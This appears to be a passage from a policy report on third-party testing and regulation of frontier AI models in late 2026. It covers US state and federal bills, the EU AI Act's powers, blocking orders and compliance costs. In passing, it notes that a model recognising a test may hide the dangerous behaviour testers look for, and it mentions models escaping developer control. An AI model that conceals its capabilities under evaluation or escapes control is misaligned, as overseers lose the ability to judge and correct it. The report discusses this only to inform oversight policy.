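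Britain's AI Security Institute also needs the developers' consent, so government testers in both countries face a milder version of the problem in Gujarat. A developer that dislikes their findings can stop giving them models to test, though it can't take away their pay. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, and if a developer refused to cooperate, it would help more than a larger budget.

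Some critics want governments to stay out of testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that a standard set of tests would help the industry but should come from the free market. It warns that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and might help the biggest ones shut out open-source rivals. The warning about rivals is somewhat persuasive, since a large company can absorb a delay more easily than a small one. The argument for leaving the tests to the market is weaker, because the plants in Gujarat's audit market mostly bought cheap, favourable reports.

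### A Massachusetts provision in limbo

Massachusetts could become the first American state to require regular outside tests of how dangerous frontier models are. The state Senate added the requirement to an economic development bill in July. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that outside organisations would review leading developers' models at least every 120 days for the risk of a catastrophe, which the provision defines much as New York's law does. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development.

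The bill also includes a yearly check of whether developers follow their own safety rules, like the audit Illinois already requires. The 120-day reviews would go further, because evaluators could judge the danger independently of those rules. If a developer had set its threshold for the hospital test at 70%, an Illinois auditor would check only whether the developer had kept to it, while a Massachusetts evaluator could say that the threshold itself was reckless.

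Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois and says the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He is probably right about the difference in cost, but lawmakers are worried about the models themselves, and the Illinois audit won't tell them much about those.

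The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that developers would hire the evaluators. This is the proposal's main flaw. Publishing the findings would help other experts spot a careless review, but it wouldn't stop a developer from quietly choosing a more lenient evaluator four months later. Legislators could fix this by having a state agency assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund that all the developers pay into.

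The provision may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House passed its own version, which has no rules on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a common text since 30 July and had not done so by 3 December. If both chambers don't pass the same bill by 5 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next session.

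### California's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The register need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. These laws will help buyers find a qualified auditor, but Gujarat's experience suggests they won't make auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

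Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should place evaluators inside the leading developers. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would have the state assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers. The bill, summarised in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), would also require all frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

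An evaluator inside the company could see a problem while there was still time to fix it. The summer's break-ins happened during testing, when an auditor who came once a year, or even every 120 days, would most likely not have been there. State assignment would also stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the trial.

AB 1 would cover more companies than SB 53. It classifies a frontier developer as large based on spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, rather than on revenue. The well-funded start-up described earlier, which escapes the heaviest duties today because its sales are low, would almost certainly be covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the current figure. The 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute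 example would then count as a frontier model in California.

The state attorney general is sponsoring the bill, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Some OpenAI employees have personally endorsed it. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text. They have only just received it, and any version they pass could be quite different.

### Shortages, conflicts of interest and leaks

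There may not be enough people who can do this work. Suppose eight developers each have one frontier model, and a serious review takes ten specialists 30 working days. Yearly reviews would need 2,400 working days, or about 11 full-time specialists. Reviews every 120 days would need about 33. These numbers are small, but developers could hire the same specialists, usually for more money. Ziosi and her co-authors say California will need a stronger community of evaluators to carry out its existing law.

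A mandate can create steady demand for audits, which gives firms a reason to train staff, but it can also attract unqualified firms that sell quick certificates. Legislators could start with the few most capable models and extend the rule as the number of good auditors grows. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation in tiers, so that a firm might qualify to test cybersecurity before it could examine a whole company. They would also let auditors work in groups, since few organisations know enough about both biology and computer security.

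Conflicts of interest would remain even if somebody else paid the auditors, because the field is small and people change jobs within it. Of the people who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI and one works at California's emergency office. Such moves are ordinary and can spread expertise, but an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, in either direction. Long waiting periods would worsen the shortage of auditors, so a regulator might apply them only to the companies an auditor has personally examined.

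Many evaluators want stricter rules for their own profession. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

Embedded evaluators would work beside the developer's staff every day and might come to share their view of what is safe. Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat trial gives some reason for optimism, since the same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. California could move evaluators to a different company every year or two and have a second team recheck some of their work.

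Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. A thief who copied a model's weights would get a product that may have cost billions of dollars, and a competitor could learn a lot from the model's training records. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. A developer can let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files at its own offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise files that are too sensitive to share, though the auditor would need some way to check that the summary was accurate.

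Giving evaluators carefully controlled access seems to add little risk. If 500 employees can already reach a model's weights, ten evaluators raise that number by 2%. The greater danger is that one auditor or government body holds several competitors' secrets, so a single theft would expose them all. Embedded evaluators can reduce this danger because the weights and records can stay inside the company and each evaluator can work with one developer at a time.

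## Deciding what follows a bad result

An independent evaluator can confirm that a model broke into 16 of 50 test servers, but somebody still has to decide whether the developer may release the model. Lawmakers have four main options, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | What happens to the model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filing only | The developer reports the result and may release the model | New York City's hiring audits; the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois |
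| Duty to fix | The developer must correct the problem or withdraw the product | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
| Power to block | The developer needs no permission, but an official can stop or restrict the model | The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models; the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills in Congress |
| Pre-release approval | The developer can't release the model until an authority agrees | FDA review of many medical devices; the MONITOR bill in Congress |

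A duty to report a bad result can overlap with a duty to add safeguards. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a company that promised stronger safeguards at a test result of 30% must add them, while a company with a vaguer framework only has to report the result. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

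A duty to fix works well when the developer can undo the damage. If a résumé screener wrongly rejects 200 people, the developer can repair it and the employer can score the applications again. Nobody can undo an attack that shuts down a hospital's emergency department, so a power to block makes more sense there.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

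The Commission can start by requesting documents. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can run its own tests on the model and demand access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined.

These powers mostly help after release, because the developer didn't need permission to release the model. They are weakest against openly released models, because nobody can recall the copies.

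The Commission is preparing investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be the first big cases. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that they could open before the end of the month. The Commission will first have to show that the AI Act covers the summer's break-ins, despite the exemption for research and testing. Even then, restricting the companies' products in Europe would be an awkward remedy, since it wouldn't make a test environment in San Francisco more secure. An order to improve the test environment, with a fine for refusing, would fit the problem better.

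### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and government evaluators would test them inside the companies before internal or external use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would go furthest on release by requiring a licence for each advanced model.

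Hashim and colleagues nevertheless call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Its main weakness is that, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

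An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A government could require such tests and still let the developer decide whether to release the model.

### How an emergency order would work

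The July version of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how much the details of a blocking power matter. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some of its terms may have changed.

Under the July text, a licensed outside organisation assesses the largest developers at least every six months. If it finds, for example, that a developer's safeguards are too weak for a model that can hack into hospital computers, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes. The assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must send a report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

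The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking these reporting rules, but none specifically for rejecting a recommended fix. Unless the department's regulations made some fixes compulsory, a developer could file its refusal on time and keep selling the model. ARI objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release models that pose serious threats.

The department could overrule the developer only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, the thresholds set in New York's law. If criminals used the model for 300 separate hospital attacks costing $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold.

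If the threshold was met, the process would be fast:

- The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem.
- The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide.
- The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only with new written findings.

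A developer could therefore lose up to 135 days of sales before the first renewal. The secretary could also issue an order narrower than a ban, such as one that lets hospital security teams keep using the model to find flaws in their own systems but blocks it for everyone else.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company that earned $40 million a day from the model could pay that and still profit. But courts could also order it to stop, and anyone who deliberately broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

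### The Anthropic draft and the stalled Senate talks

Anthropic has also proposed a blocking power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that the company gave to lawmakers. The draft uses similar thresholds and would require the danger to be imminent and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

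Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A bill that gives officials a new power can have that effect if it also limits the grounds on which they may act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June, but promised to revise it after the criticism.

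Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a draft bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

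Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published principles that call for federal standards and continuous testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she has not yet decided how to enforce them, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

All pending federal bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control that Congress, but President Trump opposes legislation and could veto it.

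### Whether federal law should override state law

For most of 2026, the hardest argument in Congress was about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June, Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* warned that the draft could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

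The July FRONTIER Act covered less but had no end date. It would have stopped states from making AI developers disclose, audit or report on catastrophic risks. States could still have regulated how employers and hospitals use AI, protected children, and enforced laws that don't single out AI developers.

Supporters want a single set of rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes their argument that consistent standards support innovation, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes a co-sponsor's warning against a "fifty-state patchwork". Such a patchwork could become a real problem. If ten states each required their own $2 million review of the same model, the developer would pay $20 million for ten very similar reports.

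So far, though, the three state frontier laws are similar, and a developer that reports serious incidents within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all of them. States could also avoid duplicate reviews by accepting one another's reports, which wouldn't require Congress to limit their powers.

Opponents worry that Congress will replace working laws with weaker ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. ARI pointed out that the July bill would have overridden state laws immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill would also have left a gap by giving large developers a year to publish a safety framework, which California already requires.

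A compromise is to let federal law set a minimum and allow states to go further. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders for this in a letter published by ARI (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promises "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. None of the three current House and Senate bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. Companies would still face different rules in different states, so the argument will probably return if more states pass laws like the one proposed in Massachusetts.

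Preemption is a better idea for some rules than for others. A single federal format for incident reports would save work without making anyone less safe. A federal ban on state testing would be much riskier, because if the federal tests turned out to be poor, no state could try better ones.

### When blocking pays

Blocking a dangerous model prevents harm, but blocking a safe one deprives people of a useful product. A power to block is worth having if:

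p · s · H > (1 − p) · f · D + C

- p is the share of models with a serious flaw.
- s is the chance that the test finds the flaw.
- H is the harm that a flawed model would do.
- f is the chance that the test wrongly fails a sound model.
- D is the cost of wrongly delaying a sound model.
- C is the cost of testing one model.

The left side is the average harm prevented per model. The right side is the average cost of wrongful delays plus the cost of the test. Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw, H is $1 billion, D is $100 million, and the test costs $5 million and wrongly fails 10% of sound models.

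- If the test finds 60% of flaws, blocking prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = $30 million of harm per model. It costs 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $14.5 million, so it pays.
- If the test finds 20% of flaws, blocking prevents only $10 million of harm and still costs $14.5 million, so it doesn't pay.

The test has to find at least 29% of flaws to break even. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for frontier models. The most doubtful is s, the share of flaws the test finds, because a model that recognises a test may hide the behaviour testers are looking for.

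Even a worthwhile blocking rule makes many mistakes. Out of 100 models, five are flawed, and the better test catches three of them. It also fails nine or ten of the 95 sound models, so roughly three-quarters of its blocks are wrong. The rule still prevents more harm than it causes, because a flawed model does ten times as much damage as a wrongful delay. But developers could point to many real cases of unfair blocks, and the public would never see the disasters that the rule prevented.

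A stricter test isn't always better. Suppose the regulator tightens the pass mark, so that the test catches 80% of flaws but wrongly fails 30% of sound models. Blocking then prevents $40 million of harm and costs $33.5 million. The net benefit falls from $15.5 million to $6.5 million per model, although the test catches more flaws.

A duty to fix flawed models may also work better than blocking them. Suppose repairs soon after release prevented 80% of the harm that blocking prevents, and an unnecessary repair cost $10 million. The net benefit would be about $18 million per model (24 − 0.95 − 5), slightly more than with blocking. For an openly released model, a later repair might prevent only 10% of that harm, and the duty to fix would lose about $3 million per model. Blocking is therefore most useful where harm comes quickly or the developer can't recall the product.

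The July FRONTIER Act defined acceptable risk in a similar way. A developer's safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. One problem is that the benefits and risks fall on different people. A model with $2 billion of benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage would easily pass, because the expected damage is only $50 million. The hospitals that would suffer the damage might reasonably object that most of the benefits go to the developer and its customers.

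### Four models in seven weeks

Pre-release approval has another cost, because every model has to wait for a decision, including those that pass. Suppose the wait costs $20 million per model. In the example with the better test, a power to block costs $14.5 million and prevents $30 million of harm. Requiring pre-release approval instead raises the cost to $34.5 million, which is more than the harm prevented.

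Developers now release models so often that reviews would overlap. Google released four in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. If an agency took 45 days to review each one, the average number under review would be:

4 models / 49 days × 45 days ≈ 3.7

Between three and four Google models would be waiting at any time. Google would have about three newer models ready by the time the agency approved the first. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme with a 30-day review. A review of that length would reduce the average number of models waiting to 2.4.

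Reviewers would also struggle to keep up. At that pace, Google would submit about 30 models a year. If each review took ten specialists 30 working days, Google alone would need about 41 full-time reviewers. That is more than eight developers combined would need under the 120-day schedule proposed in Massachusetts.

An agency could save time by fully reviewing only models that are clearly more capable than those it has already approved, and screening the rest in a few days. It could also start its review before the model is finished. A 45-day review of GPT-4 could have been done during the six months when OpenAI was using the model only internally, without delaying its public launch. The final version would still need a short check, because later training can change a model's behaviour.

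The same pace is a strong argument against a long delay before a law takes effect. A company that kept up Google's autumn rate would release about 45 models in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

### Retesting after updates

A model can pass its test and become dangerous later. The July FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. The definition covers changes in how people can use a model. It might not cover further training that only makes the model more skilled, unless the result counts as a new model. The bill would require the department to write more detailed criteria within 180 days.

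Small updates can also add up. Suppose a rule requires a new test only when an update raises the model's score on the hospital test by at least five percentage points. A developer could then make five updates that add four points each, raising the score from 28% to 48%, without triggering a new test, even though the score passes the 30% threshold for stronger safeguards. The rule should instead measure the change from the last version that an evaluator fully tested, which would require a new test at the second update. The quick check would need more than 50 servers, because with 50, a four-point change is only two servers and could easily be chance.

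A fixed schedule alone isn't enough either, because at Google's autumn pace a company would release about 15 models between six-monthly assessments. The July FRONTIER Act therefore required assessors to report within seven days if they concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Officials could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change.

Regulators can agree in advance on planned changes to everyday tools, as the FDA does with medical devices. This works less well for general-purpose models, because their developers often can't predict what a new version will be able to do.

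A blocking order also has to cover copies and variants. Otherwise, a developer could retrain a blocked model for a day and release it under another name. The July text extended an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs.

### Who pays for compliance

The most detailed public cost estimates are for the EU's high-risk systems. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that a developer would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 bringing an average €170,000 system into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 having it checked, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These are forecasts, and legislators have since changed the Act.

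A small company may pay far more for its first product. A 2021 study led by the think tank CEPS for the Commission estimated that a new quality-management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. If the résumé firm had annual sales of €2 million and no such system, setting one up would cost 10% to 17% of a year's revenue. The added cost would be very small for a large company that already has a system or can spread the cost over 50 products.

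The AI Act limits a small company's fine for breaking the high-risk rules to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. The résumé firm would pay at most €60,000, or 3% of its turnover, which is much less than the cost of the quality-management system. A fine alone might not persuade the firm to comply, but national authorities can also order it to take the screener off the market, which would end its business.

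Frontier testing is cheap compared with frontier development. The 120-day reviews in the previous section would need about 33 specialists for eight developers. At $600,000 per specialist, including equipment and overheads, they would cost about $20 million a year, or $2.5 million per developer. The July FRONTIER Act reserved outside safety assessments for companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the reviews would add less than 0.1% to such a company's spending.

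Delaying a model's release can cost its developer much more than testing it. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a 45-day delay would cost $450 million in sales, 180 times as much as a year of reviews. Regulators who want to reduce the burden on developers should focus on making reviews faster rather than cheaper.

Under the July bill, developers would have paid a registration fee and the fees of their own auditors and assessors. Taxpayers would have paid for most of the government's other work, including preparing the technical case for an emergency order. The bill would also have protected licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they had assessed. This would have encouraged firms to enter a risky business, but it would have left victims with no claim against an assessor that was merely careless. The main penalty for such an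 assessor would have been losing its licence.

### Small firms and slower progress

Small firms worry less about the cost of a single test than about needing permission from an agency that large companies know how to lobby. Legislators can exempt them, and the July FRONTIER Act mostly did. It required yearly audits only of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The start-up described earlier, with $80 million in sales, would have to arrange these audits once its three-year AI spending reached $1 billion, but it wouldn't need the six-monthly assessments.

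The July bill let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small firms from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it would also prevent officials from responding if a company learned to build a dangerous model for much less money.

Delaying a model's release can also make people less safe, which is OpenAI's objection to the Massachusetts reviews. This is a good argument for letting people who defend computer systems use the model during a review, and the July FRONTIER Act allowed for such exceptions. It is a weaker argument for releasing the model to everyone, since attackers would get it the same day.

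### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. It might delay a chatbot that criticises the president and quickly approve one made by a friend, citing safety in both cases. This is a serious worry in the United States, given the White House's dispute with Anthropic.

The July FRONTIER Act had several protections. Final orders would need written reasons, the secretary would have to publish them with any necessary redactions, and a federal court could overturn the orders. Congressional committees would be notified of every order within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

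These protections have gaps. The secretary, a political appointee, could overrule the department's AI security official. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days of sales at a critical moment. The president could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for acting, such as a risk to military supply chains.

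Congress could narrow these gaps by giving the decision to an independent commission with members from both parties, and by letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days. A commission would be slower, so it might need the power to halt a model for 72 hours in an emergency.

Leaving the power out of the law doesn't remove the risk of misuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration still had not published the voluntary framework behind it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A company that suspects unfair treatment under such a system has no published standard to cite and no clear decision to challenge in court. A statute that required written reasons, deadlines and judicial review would give the government more formal power but make that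 power harder to abuse.
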